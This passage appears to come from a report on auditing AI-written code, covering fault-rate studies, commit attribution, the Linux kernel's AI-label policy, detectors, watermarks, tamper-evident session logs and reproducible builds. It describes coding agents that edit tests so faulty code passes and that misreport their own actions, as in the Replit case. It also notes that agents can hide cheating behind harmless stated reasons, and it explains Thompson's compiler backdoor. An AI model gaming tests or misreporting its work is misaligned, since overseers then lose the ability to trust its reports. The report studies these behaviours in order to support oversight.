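The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, but only Amazon has the figures needed to check it. If agents write 80% of a company's changes and have a part in 80% of its outages, their changes are no more likely to cause an outage than changes written by people. If agents write 20% of the changes and have a part in the same share of outages, their changes are sixteen times as likely to cause one. Incident reports don't include the number of changes that caused no trouble or the record of human engineers doing the same work. A Wiz researcher told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same fault as Moltbook's in many other applications built with AI, but the rate can't be calculated without knowing how many applications Wiz examined.

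The reports also over-represent failures that outsiders could see. The Replit case became public because an angry customer had a large audience, and the Moltbook case because researchers could reach the database from the open internet. A fault in a hospital's internal booking system or a valve controller would not become public in either way, so the lack of reported failures in such systems is weak evidence that none have occurred.

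Accounts of a public case can become less accurate as they spread. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives "permanent data loss" as part of its reason for classing the event as an incident, although Lemkin had recovered his data. A label marks the entry's summary as AI-generated. Anyone who used that database to count incidents by severity would have misclassified this one.

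### AI-written and human C++ under four kinds of check

Measuring a fault rate requires many programs written for the same tasks, some by models and some by people. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,223 programs by three models and 1,695 by people, all for 851 programming-contest problems. The programs are in C++, which allows a program to write past the end of its allotted memory. This can corrupt other data or let an attacker in.

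The researchers ran ordinary tests and three kinds of safety check. Static analysis tools search the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to a program to report memory errors and overflowing numbers while the tests run. A bounded model checker searches mathematically for any input that would cause such an error, but follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds. The researchers used one called ESBMC, with a limit of ten rounds.

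| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds, AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (cppcheck) | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| Static analysis (clang-tidy) | 30% | 59% | not given |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| Bounded model checker | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

The sanitizer rates cover programs that compiled, and the model checker's rates cover programs on which it reached a verdict. A number above 1 in the last column means the check was more likely to flag AI code. The adjustment accounts for several programs sharing each problem. It also accounts for the proportion of tests a program passed in the sanitizer results, and for program length in the cppcheck results.

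The sanitizer result is the most worrying, because sanitizers report errors that actually occurred. It was also stable: when each model wrote three separate solutions to every problem, the sanitizer error rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points between sets. But the comparison is biased against the models, because the contests had already accepted the human programs, while the AI programs were first drafts. Of the 614 AI programs that the sanitizers flagged, 600 had also failed at least one ordinary test, so a normal test pipeline would have stopped them.

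Among programs that passed every test, the order reverses, with sanitizers flagging 1.8% of the AI programs and 3.6% of the human ones. Mahmud and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison because only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, against 75% of the human ones, so the passing programs are a selected group. They prefer the adjusted figure, in which AI code still has about twice the odds of an error. But for a company that merges only code that passes its tests, the passing programs are the closer comparison, and they do not support the view that AI code is worse.

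The checks also disagreed about which programs were faulty. Of the programs that had run a test, 1,817 were flagged by the sanitizers or the model checker, but only 120 were flagged by both. This is partly because the model checker reached a verdict on just 40% of all the programs. It also covers inputs that the contest rules exclude. It flagged one program because of what would happen if a user entered the most negative number the computer can store. Nobody will enter that number in a contest, but an attacker might enter it on a hospital website. The model checker also passed a program whose counter overflows after about two billion rounds of a loop, because it had checked only ten rounds.

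All three models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have long since overtaken them. Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about leading commercial models, so their 9.3% figure should not be applied to code that agents were writing in late 2026.

### Pass rates without security instructions

Figures for newer models come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that model-written code passes Veracode's security tests 56% of the time on average, almost the same as a year before. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks, according to the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68% and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max worst at 50%. Results were especially poor for cross-site scripting, a flaw that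 lets an attacker plant a program in a web page that runs in other visitors' browsers. The models avoided it only 15% of the time, according to *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

Veracode benefits when buyers are alarmed, and its press release ends by recommending its own products. Security mattered in every task, so the 56% figure does not mean that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. The release includes no human score on the same tasks. Its averages for coding models and general-purpose models are 51% and 52%, so the 56% presumably covers a different set of models, which makes the claim that nothing has improved harder to assess. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 at the top of its range with its GPT-6 models.

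The test conditions matter more. Veracode tested models on their own, with no agent to run the code, no reviewer and no instruction to make the code secure. A failure could therefore mean that the model can't write the secure version, or that it can but wasn't told to.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tried to separate these explanations by giving the model security requirements before it wrote any code. A tool with no access to the tests selected the requirements relevant to each task from Farinha's own open-source manual. On 59 short Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46. On 28 larger tasks, the model wrote complete web applications, which the benchmark attacked with real exploits. The share of working applications that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%. Much of the weakness in the original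 code therefore seems to have come from unstated requirements.

The gain is smaller if the code also has to work. The number of programs that were both secure and fully functional rose from 12 to 18 of the 59, which could be chance (p = 0.109). For the 28 web applications, it rose from 17 to 18. With the requirements, six web applications failed functional tests that the originals had passed. Two contained plain coding errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters when the test used "pass1", and another would not start with the 11-character secret the benchmark supplied.

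Farinha's study tested the author's own product, with each task run once per condition and a language model judging the Python results. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the code, except for the web applications described here, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Anthropic has since released stronger models than either. Newer models may infer more of the unstated requirements, but not those the customer has never decided.

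## Records of which model wrote the code, and how

To find out whether Moltbook's founder or a model left out the database rules, an investigator would need attribution, which records who wrote each line, and the session log, which records how the work went. A few words per change are enough for attribution, but a session log can run to thousands of pages. Most of the public argument has been about attribution, perhaps because it looks easy to provide.

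### Labels on commits

The simplest form of attribution is a line at the end of a commit message, such as `Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2`. Git computes a commit's identifier partly from its message, so changing the label later would change the identifier. The label may still be wrong, because Git accepts whatever the engineer or the agent types. It also covers the whole commit. If the engineer wrote the code that reads the pressure sensor and the agent wrote the closing rule, an auditor who finds the wrong comparison can't tell from the label who made the mistake.

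A digital signature could at least show who vouched for a label. In April 2026, Blake (2026) proposed an optional signed label, "Acted-By", for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The signature covered a fingerprint of all the project's files. But kernel developers send their changes by email, and by the time a maintainer applies one, the rest of the code has usually changed, so the fingerprint no longer matches and the signature fails. Blake conceded that this would happen to most kernel submissions and withdrew the proposal.

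### The Agent Trace format

To attribute single lines, a tool has to keep a separate record. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for such records, published by the company behind the Cursor code editor. Version 0.1.0 dates from January 2026. Suppose the water company's agent wrote the three-line valve rule on lines 12 to 14 of a file called `valve.c`. The agent's tool would then store a record with these fields:

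| Field | Required? | Content | In the valve example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `version` | yes | version of the format | 0.1.0 |
| `id` | yes | unique identifier of the record | a long random code |
| `timestamp` | yes | time of recording | 2 March 2026, 10:15 |
| `vcs` | no | version control system and commit | Git, commit 4be19c |
| `tool` | no | name and version of the recording tool | the coding agent, version 3.1 |
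| `files` | yes | path of each file concerned | `valve.c` |
| `conversations` | yes, for each file | exchanges that produced code in the file, with optional links to them | one, with a link to the session |
| `contributor` | no | human, AI, mixed or unknown, and optionally the model | AI, with the model's name and version |
| `ranges` | yes, for each conversation | first and last line | 12 to 14 |
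| `content_hash` | no | short fingerprint of those lines | eight characters |
| `metadata` | no | anything the vendor adds | a confidence of 0.95 |

The contributor normally applies to a whole conversation, but a tool can override it for one range, for example when one agent hands over to another halfway through.

Line numbers go out of date when someone edits the file, so the format ties them to the recorded commit. If an engineer later inserts a ten-line comment at the top of `valve.c`, the rule moves to lines 22 to 24. An auditor who wants to know who wrote line 23 first runs Git's "blame" command, which finds the last commit to change a line. It returns 4be19c, because adding the comment did not change the rule. The auditor then looks up the record for that commit and file, and searches its ranges for the line's old number, 13, which Git can also report, because a search for 23 would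 find nothing.

The method works until someone changes the line or its commit is replaced. If a formatting tool changes the indentation of the whole file, blame by default returns the formatting commit, and the auditor has to step back past it to find the model. If an engineer corrects `>` to `>=`, blame returns the engineer's commit for the entire line, although the model wrote the rest of it. If the team combined the pull request's commits when it merged them, the record points to commit 4be19c, which no longer exists in the main history. Rebases also give commits new identifiers. Cursor leaves the handling of merges and rebases to whoever implements the format, and expects different solutions.

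The content fingerprint helps an auditor trace code that has moved. If the rule ends up in another file, the auditor can compute the fingerprint of its three lines and search the records for a match, provided nobody has changed a character. Cursor's examples use a fast fingerprint called murmur3, shown as eight characters. That allows about 4.3 billion different values, so once a project has about 77,000 different ranges on record, there is an even chance that two of them share a fingerprint. Anyone can also construct different text with the same murmur3 value, so a match is good enough for finding moved code but doesn't prove that nobody altered it.

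Several gaps matter more to an auditor than this. The commit is an optional field, and Cursor's example of a minimal valid record omits both it and the name of the model. Without the commit, the line numbers refer to an unknown version of the file, so nobody can use the record to trace a line. Cursor's definition of a contribution includes deletions, but the format requires every range to have a first and a last line, and a deleted line has neither. If the agent removed the check for a missing sensor reading, or the one test at exactly 6.0 bar, the format would have no place to attribute the removal. It also has no signature field, so whoever stores the records can rewrite them. The formal schema allows only two-part version numbers like 1.0 and would reject Cursor's own examples.

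The format deliberately does not cover legal ownership, copyright, the model's training data or code quality, and it does not prescribe an interface. It also does not specify where to store the records. They can't be stored in the commit they describe, because adding a record that contains the commit's identifier would change that identifier. Cursor mentions local files, a database and Git notes as possibilities. If an agent writes a script that then writes the code, Cursor wants the code attributed to the agent, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

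### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel's developers have argued openly about attribution, and they changed their rules twice in 2026. The policy began with Levin's proposal, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, which followed their annual Maintainers Summit in 2025. The rules have always forbidden AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which a contributor uses to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement about the right to submit the code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only humans can legally make this certification. The person who submits the code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it.

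A second rule asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" label naming the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Torvalds (2026), who founded the project, argued in January that people who send in careless AI code would not label it, and that "the documentation is for good actors".

On 1 July, in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, the maintainer Brauner (2026) objected to naming models. He complained that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies, and he saw no use for the details. He would have preferred to require no disclosure at all, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule. As a compromise, he suggested the label "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to look carefully.

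Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could find commits that might be affected if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. Corbet (2026) would not guess whether either use would ever prove worthwhile. Theodore Ts'o raised the practical objection that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

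The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the label. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected. He wanted to know when a model had helped because he reviewed such patches differently, though he had no interest in statistics or in the wording. Kroah-Hartman (2026) thought that if contributors lied when he asked, the fault was theirs.

Corbet put Brauner's compromise forward as a formal patch on 22 July. He reported in the accompanying message that at least one maintainer was stripping the labels out of patches before applying them, and asked whether removing the model names would end the practice. So a commit in the kernel's history could lack a label even though its author had supplied one. In the same discussion Konstantin Ryabitsev, another developer, showed that an agent could easily learn to record how a contributor had used it, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". For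 an audit this may be more useful than the model's name, because it shows that the same model wrote the code and its tests.

The Linux kernel documentation included the plain "LLM" label by September, but on 8 October about 30 developers at the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague, agreed to abandon it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives low compliance as the main reason. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Torvalds suspected that many were ashamed, and worried that a compulsory label would scare people away from the tools. Shuah Khan, another maintainer, still found the label useful. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By early November the documentation no longer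 mentioned the label.

Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Attendees at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The project's Git history doesn't include cover letters, so an auditor would have to find the email in the mailing list's archive and match it to the commits. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids "assisted-by" lines in commits, according to one developer in the July discussion.

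This arrangement suits a reviewer, who needs the information for a few days while deciding how closely to read a patch, but not an auditor who arrives three years later with a list of commits. The kernel's rules do still require an AI assistant that fixes a bug to state plainly if it could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test the fix, which is useful to both the reviewer and the auditor.

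### What an auditor loses when the model is not named

*Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the personal blog LPAR, objects that when serious defects appear in the kernel, it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced them. The post also argues that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, though it concedes that the case law is unsettled. The licence depends on copyright, which US law does not grant to purely AI-generated work, and applicants who register a mixed work are supposed to say which parts people wrote.

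The loss for security depends on how many people were using the label. Linux Stans reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the development of version 7.3 carried one. Suppose a single model wrote 1,000 of the 18,533 changes and was later found to repeat a dangerous mistake. If contributors had labelled one in ten of those 1,000 with the model's name, an auditor searching for that name would find 100 and miss 900. With the plain "LLM" label, the auditor would have to read all 1,884 labelled changes to find the same 100. With no label, the auditor would have to search all 18,533.

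Knowing which model wrote the code hardly matters for some faults. If a model's habit is a recognisable pattern, such as omitting a check on the length of an input, a static analysis tool can look for it in all the code, whoever wrote it. The model's name is more useful when the fault is hard to describe in advance, as with the valve rule. Nothing about `>` is suspicious unless the reader knows the requirement, so an auditor has to compare the code with its specification. Nobody could do that for every commit in the project, but an auditor with a list of one model's commits could usefully check those.

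An auditor who doesn't know which model wrote a patch will also find it hard to judge a later review. The kernel now has an AI reviewer called Sashiko, and *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a plan to run several leading models on each patch to weed out false findings. If one of them also wrote the patch, it may repeat its own mistake when it reviews the code, and the auditor can't rule that out unless the history identifies the model that wrote it.

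Calculating a model's fault rate requires a full list of the changes it made. A company can keep this list privately even if its public history omits it. The water company has more reason to keep one than the kernel project does, because it pays for its models, controls its developers' machines and can require the tool to write the record automatically.

### How often developers disclose AI use

The kernel's figures show disclosure rising slowly. Corbet counted 706 labelled commits in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total, and the share for version 7.3 was about 10%. Nobody knows how many changes were AI-assisted, so the share of them that carried the label is unknown. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the Prague summit that about 90% of contributors now use language models. Dividing the share of labelled commits by that 90% would give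 a misleading disclosure rate, because the 90% would include someone who uses a model for only one patch in twenty.

A broader study, *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025), examined 14,300 GitHub commits and found that 29.5% explicitly credited an AI tool. It also reported AI use in 95.2% of the commits, but Kraishan found the commits by searching for AI-related terms, so this figure does not measure how common AI-written code is. The search also missed commits by developers who used a model without mentioning it, so the true rate of disclosure among AI-assisted commits was probably lower than 29.5%.

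The rate also varied widely between tools, from 80.5% for Claude to 9.0% for GitHub's Copilot. Whether a record exists seems to depend mostly on whether a program writes it automatically. Claude Code adds a credit to its commits by default, whereas a developer who accepts Copilot's suggestions while typing makes the commit by hand. Differences in developers' honesty are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

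### Detecting AI-written code afterwards

If nobody recorded the author, an auditor could try to recognise a model's work from the code itself, as experienced reviewers often believe they can. One kernel developer pointed out in the July discussion that this doesn't help with enforcement, because a contributor can deny using AI, and even when a patch has many signs of AI authorship "there is no definite proof".

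Automatic detectors are classifiers trained on samples of human and AI code. Their usefulness depends on their error rates and on what proportion of the code is AI-written. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 changes.

| AI-written changes | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged changes that are AI-written |
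|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 10% |
| 950 | 855 | 2 or 3 | over 99% | 67% |

The first row might describe a waterworks that hardly uses AI, where engineers would have written nearly three in four of the flagged changes without AI. The last row resembles an AI company, where a model would have written two thirds of the changes that the detector clears. These fixed error rates also ignore some conditions that real detectors face. The next model may write in a different style from the ones in the training samples, and a three-line function gives a classifier little evidence. Much code is also mixed, and neither label is correct when, for example, an engineer has rewritten half of an agent's function.

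Detection can still give a rough estimate of how much AI-written code a large project contains, because an analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct the total for them. It can't support a claim about who wrote a particular line.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's operator adds to the text while the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describes the best-known scheme. A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step, the operator uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a new green group and red group, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. People can't see the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

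Say that half of all possible tokens are green at each step. Unmarked text of *T* tokens then contains about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If a text has *g* green tokens, its score is

z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2).

A score above 4 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In code, though, the model often has no choice of token. After `return pressure_bar`, the rule needs a comparison, and the program would not compile if the model picked a green token that wasn't one. If the valve function has 20 tokens and the model could freely vary only four, those four are all green, and about eight of the other 16 are green by luck. The score is then (12 − 10)/2.24, or about 0.9, and unmarked code would score at least that high one time in four. A file of 2,000 tokens with the same proportion of free choices would score about 8.9, which is overwhelming evidence of a watermark. So a watermark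 might show that a model wrote most of a long file, but it can't show who wrote the line with the wrong comparison.

Editing the code also weakens the watermark. Renaming the variables changes many tokens, and asking a second model to rewrite the function replaces nearly all of them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Only someone with the key can check for it, so an outside auditor would depend on the AI company's cooperation. For a firm that wants to know where its code came from, a record made by the harness takes less work and is more exact. A watermark is mainly of interest where someone has a reason to hide the source, but that person can remove it.

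### Session logs

An auditor can know for certain which model wrote `>` on line 13 and still not know why. The engineer's paraphrase may have caused the mistake, the model may have misread a correct instruction, or it may have written `>=` at first and changed it to satisfy a wrong test. These causes need different remedies, and the auditor can tell them apart only by reading the session log.

The log has to include more than the chat. It should record the exact version of the model, the standing instructions that the harness adds to each prompt, the full output of every command, and the contents of the files as the model read them, since they may have changed later. It should also record approvals, because an engineer who clicked "allow" forty times in ten minutes probably wasn't reading the commands. Even a log this complete won't always show why the model wrote what it did, because it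 records the model's inputs and outputs but not the computation between them.

Storage is the smallest of the costs. If a typical log is two megabytes, a company that merges 30,000 changes a day, as Anthropic did in September 2026, adds 60 gigabytes a day, or about 22 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year of logs costs around $440 a month. Reading them all would be much harder, so in practice auditors will sample the logs or read a particular one after something has gone wrong.

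Secrets are a more serious problem. An agent looking for the cause of a failed connection may open a settings file that contains the database password, and the harness then copies the password into the log. This makes a collection of such logs an attractive target for attackers. Personal data can get into the logs the same way. An agent investigating why a patient's booking failed may query the live database, and the patient's name and appointment end up in a record that the hospital never intended to hold medical data. The hospital then has to protect that record, limit who reads it and possibly delete parts of it. The prompts also show how each engineer works, including every naive question. Staff who expect a manager to read their prompts may move their questions to a private account, which keeps no company record.

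The obvious answer is to remove the sensitive parts, but a producer who can edit a log can also remove the incriminating parts. Cryptography gives a way to allow the first without the second. The harness computes a fingerprint of each entry as it arrives and combines it with everything before it. If *e₁, e₂, …* are the entries and *H* is a cryptographic fingerprint function, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ, rᵢ)),

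where *rᵢ* is a fresh random number stored with the entry. The company gives the last value to an outside party when it merges the code. If anyone later alters, reorders or drops an entry, the recomputed chain ends in a different value. To take out a password, the company deletes the entry and its random number but keeps their joint fingerprint. The chain still checks out, and the auditor sees that one entry is missing, and where. Without the random number, someone could guess a short password by trying candidates until one gave the right fingerprint.

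A chain like this protects the log only from the moment the outside party receives the last value. It can't show that the harness recorded everything, or that nobody ran a second session without the harness. The links in an Agent Trace record offer even less protection, because they give the address of a conversation but no fingerprint of it. The company that hosts the conversation can change or delete it without changing the record.

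### Tying code to its task and checks

A complete log of a long session is hard to use because the answer to a simple question may be spread over hundreds of entries. AuditCoder and TraceCoder address this by linking each piece of code to its task and the checks on it. For the valve, such a record would connect the requirement to close at 6.0 bar or more with the function `must_close`, the function with its tests, and each test with its latest result.

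An auditor can follow these links in both directions, looking for requirements that have no code or no test, and for code that serves no requirement. The second search would expose decisions that an agent made on its own. If the agent decided that the valve should stay open when the sensor sends no reading, the code for this would not be linked to any requirement, and somebody at the water company could then decide whether the agent's choice was right.

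The reliability of links from code and tests to requirements depends on what created them. A record can correctly link a test at 7.0 bar to its requirement even though the test can't detect the wrong comparison. If the agent supplies the links itself, it may also attach a line of code to the nearest plausible requirement to avoid leaving a gap. An auditor can check a sample of links by hand far more quickly than they could reconstruct them from a log.

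### Stated reasons and observed effects

EPISTEME adds the agent's purpose to the record. For each command, its harness stores the agent's stated reason alongside the effect that the harness observes, and an automatic check looks for contradictions between the two. If an agent stated that it was only reading `valve.c` but the harness recorded a change to the file, the check would raise an alarm.

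In a test on 49 runs in which agents had cheated, EPISTEME's records exposed the cheating in 44. All 44 were identified from the agents' own stated reasons, and the automatic consistency check alone exposed none. With so few runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%.

The automatic check failed because a contradiction between an agent's stated reason and the observed effect appears only if the agent misdescribes what it is doing, and these agents seem to have described it accurately enough. Suppose the valve code contains the wrong comparison and the test at 6.0 bar fails. The agent edits the test to expect an open valve and gives as its reason "update the test to match the current behaviour". The harness observes a change to the test file, which agrees with the stated reason even though the agent has cheated.

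The result therefore depends on what the agents wrote about themselves, which is less reliable than the observed effects. An ordinary program recorded that a file changed, and would have done so whatever the model wrote. An agent's stated reason is closer to testimony, and it can be as wrong as the Replit agent's statements about its own actions.

An agent's stated reason for a change is stronger evidence when it admits cheating than when it sounds harmless. An agent that is doing its job has little cause to write that it is changing a test to get a pass, so an auditor should take such a statement seriously and can confirm it from the recorded change. A harmless reason is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how often cheating runs produce an incriminating one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and that honest runs never produce an incriminating reason. At EPISTEME's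 rate, about 90 of the cheating runs would produce one. About ten of the remaining 910 runs would still involve cheating, so a clean record lowers the chance of cheating from 10% to about 1%. If only 20 of the 100 cheating runs produced an incriminating reason, a clean record would lower the chance only to about 8%.

If a developer penalises a model in training for stating bad reasons, the model may cheat less, but it could easily cheat as often and state better reasons. The two outcomes would look the same from the declared reasons alone. A company that wants to keep using these reasons as evidence should therefore keep them out of training. It should also check periodically how many runs they still expose on tasks where it already knows the agent cheated.

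## Rebuilding a program and regenerating its code

An auditor has to decide whether to believe a session log or a stated reason, but can check some steps better by repeating them. If the valve controller's supplier claims that the program in the controller came from a particular commit, an auditor can compile that commit and compare the two programs. If the supplier claims that the source code came from a particular prompt, the auditor can send the prompt to the same model again, but will probably get different code. That difference would not disprove the supplier's claim, because an honest supplier's prompt would also produce different code.

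### From source code to program

A reproducible build yields a bit-for-bit identical program from the same source, environment and instructions. The auditor obtains the source commit, the build commands and the exact versions of the compiler and every library, then recreates the environment on a separate machine, runs the build and computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. If it matches the fingerprint of the program in the controller, the supplier's claim that the program was built from that source holds, unless something corrupted both builds in the same way.

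Most software fails this check until someone works on it. Timestamps are the most common cause. Many build tools write the current date and time into the program, so two builds a minute apart differ. The usual fix is to set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which makes the tools use a date from the source code, such as that of the last commit. File order is another cause, because two machines may list the same folder in different orders, and a tool that joins the files as listed then produces two different programs. Compilers may also store the path of the folder they ran in, so a build in Anna's home folder differs from one in Ben's. These differences don't affect when the valve closes, but they matter because an auditor who finds a thousand differing bytes can't easily tell a harmless timestamp from a planted instruction.

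Free software projects have made the most progress on reproducible builds. Debian, a large Linux distribution, began working on them in 2013, and more than 90% of its packages built reproducibly by July 2017. The FreeBSD operating system has built reproducibly since October 2025. When Ladisa, Plate and colleagues surveyed 17 experts on protecting software from tampering, 10 rated the usefulness of reproducible builds as very high, and 12 rated their cost as high.

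Repeating a build gives stronger evidence than showing that it could be repeated. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, reserves the term "verified reproducible" for builds that two or more independent platforms have confirmed. Platforms that all run the same pipeline software aren't independent, because an attacker who finds one flaw in it can compromise them all. Independent rebuilding is harder for closed-source software, because the owner must either show the code to outside rebuilders or pay for several separate build systems in-house. A supplier of valve controllers might let one test laboratory rebuild its code under a confidentiality agreement, which would be much better than having no outside rebuild.

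### Faults that appear in no source code

An auditor who rebuilds a program with a corrupted compiler will reproduce the corruption, and the fingerprints will match. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, set out the most troubling form of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A compiler is itself a program, and an earlier version of the same compiler usually compiles it. Thompson's attacker exploits this as follows:

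1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the login program, it inserts a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the result and deletes both rules from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still puts the password into every login program it translates, and both rules into every compiler. Someone could read every line of source code on the machine without finding the password or the rules. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves, which would rule out almost all software.

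David A. Wheeler published a practical reply, "diverse double-compiling", in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose an auditor suspects compiler A, which its makers say they compiled from source S using A itself. The auditor finds a second compiler, T, that other people wrote independently.

1. The auditor compiles S with T. The result, X, differs from A in its bits, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave exactly as S prescribes.
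2. The auditor compiles S again, this time with X. The result is Y.

Since X behaves as S prescribes, it should compile S into the same output as an untampered A would, so Y and A should be identical. If A contains Thompson's rules, the two will differ. T can be slow and can even contain traps of its own, as long as they don't corrupt this compilation in the same way. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in compatible ways. The method needs a reproducible build, since a single timestamp would make Y and A differ even without tampering. It establishes only that the compiler matches its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

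### Why the same prompt gives different code

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model has written `return pressure_bar` and scores `>=` at 2.0 and `>` at 1.0, with everything else negligible. At a temperature of 1, the faulty `>` has a 27% chance. At 0.5 its chance falls to 12%, and at zero the server simply takes the highest score, so it should write `>=` every time.

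In practice, the output varies even at temperature zero because the scores vary slightly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates the effect with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals.

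The order of the additions changes mainly because a server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. An engineer's prompt may share the machine with two other requests at night and two hundred at noon. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the common explanation, that a graphics chip's many processors finish their work unpredictably, was not the cause. When its researchers repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on such a chip, the bits never changed. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it generates afterward builds on that token.

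So two runs are more likely to differ where a requirement is ambiguous. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities in four fairly small models while varying the other requests in the batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. A model that reads "close at 6.0 bar or more" presumably gives `>=` nearly all the probability, so rounding won't change the result. If the prompt asks for "above 6 bar" and a comment in the file reads "6.0 or more", the probabilities of `>` and `>=` may be close enough for rounding to determine which one the model produces.

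Vendors also retire old models, so an auditor who arrives three years later may be unable to send the prompt to the same model. Training the model again would not solve this. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that the finished model depends on the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn in training, the software and the hardware, and that publishing all of these still wouldn't guarantee an identical copy.

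Even a model that is still on sale may have changed. OpenAI promises that a "pinned" version stays stable, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* that nobody has shown how well the promise holds. They tried to repeat 18 published software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models. Only five came with materials complete enough to run, and of those, two reproduced in part and none fully. Missing files therefore stopped more of these attempts than model changes did, and a company that wants its work to be repeatable can at least keep the files.

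A coding agent's work is harder to repeat than a single reply, because the files, command outputs and people involved must also be the same. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes an agent that translated six programs from C to Rust. A person intervened 29 times, three of them to make design decisions that someone else might have made differently. Each translation cost between $460 and $1,780 and took 28 to 90 hours, so the researchers did not repeat them. An auditor may not even know which model to run, because several agents let users choose among models but leave no trace of the choice, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026).

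### How much the code varies

The amount of variation differs greatly between models. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) ran models at temperature zero and asked them to write the same small program, a queue that serves the most urgent item first. Most models wrote it 50 times, though some tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had only ten runs.

| Model | Share of runs with identical code |
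|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0% (50 different programs in 50 runs) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30–64%, depending on the experiment |
| Devstral-2512 | 52% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | about 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |

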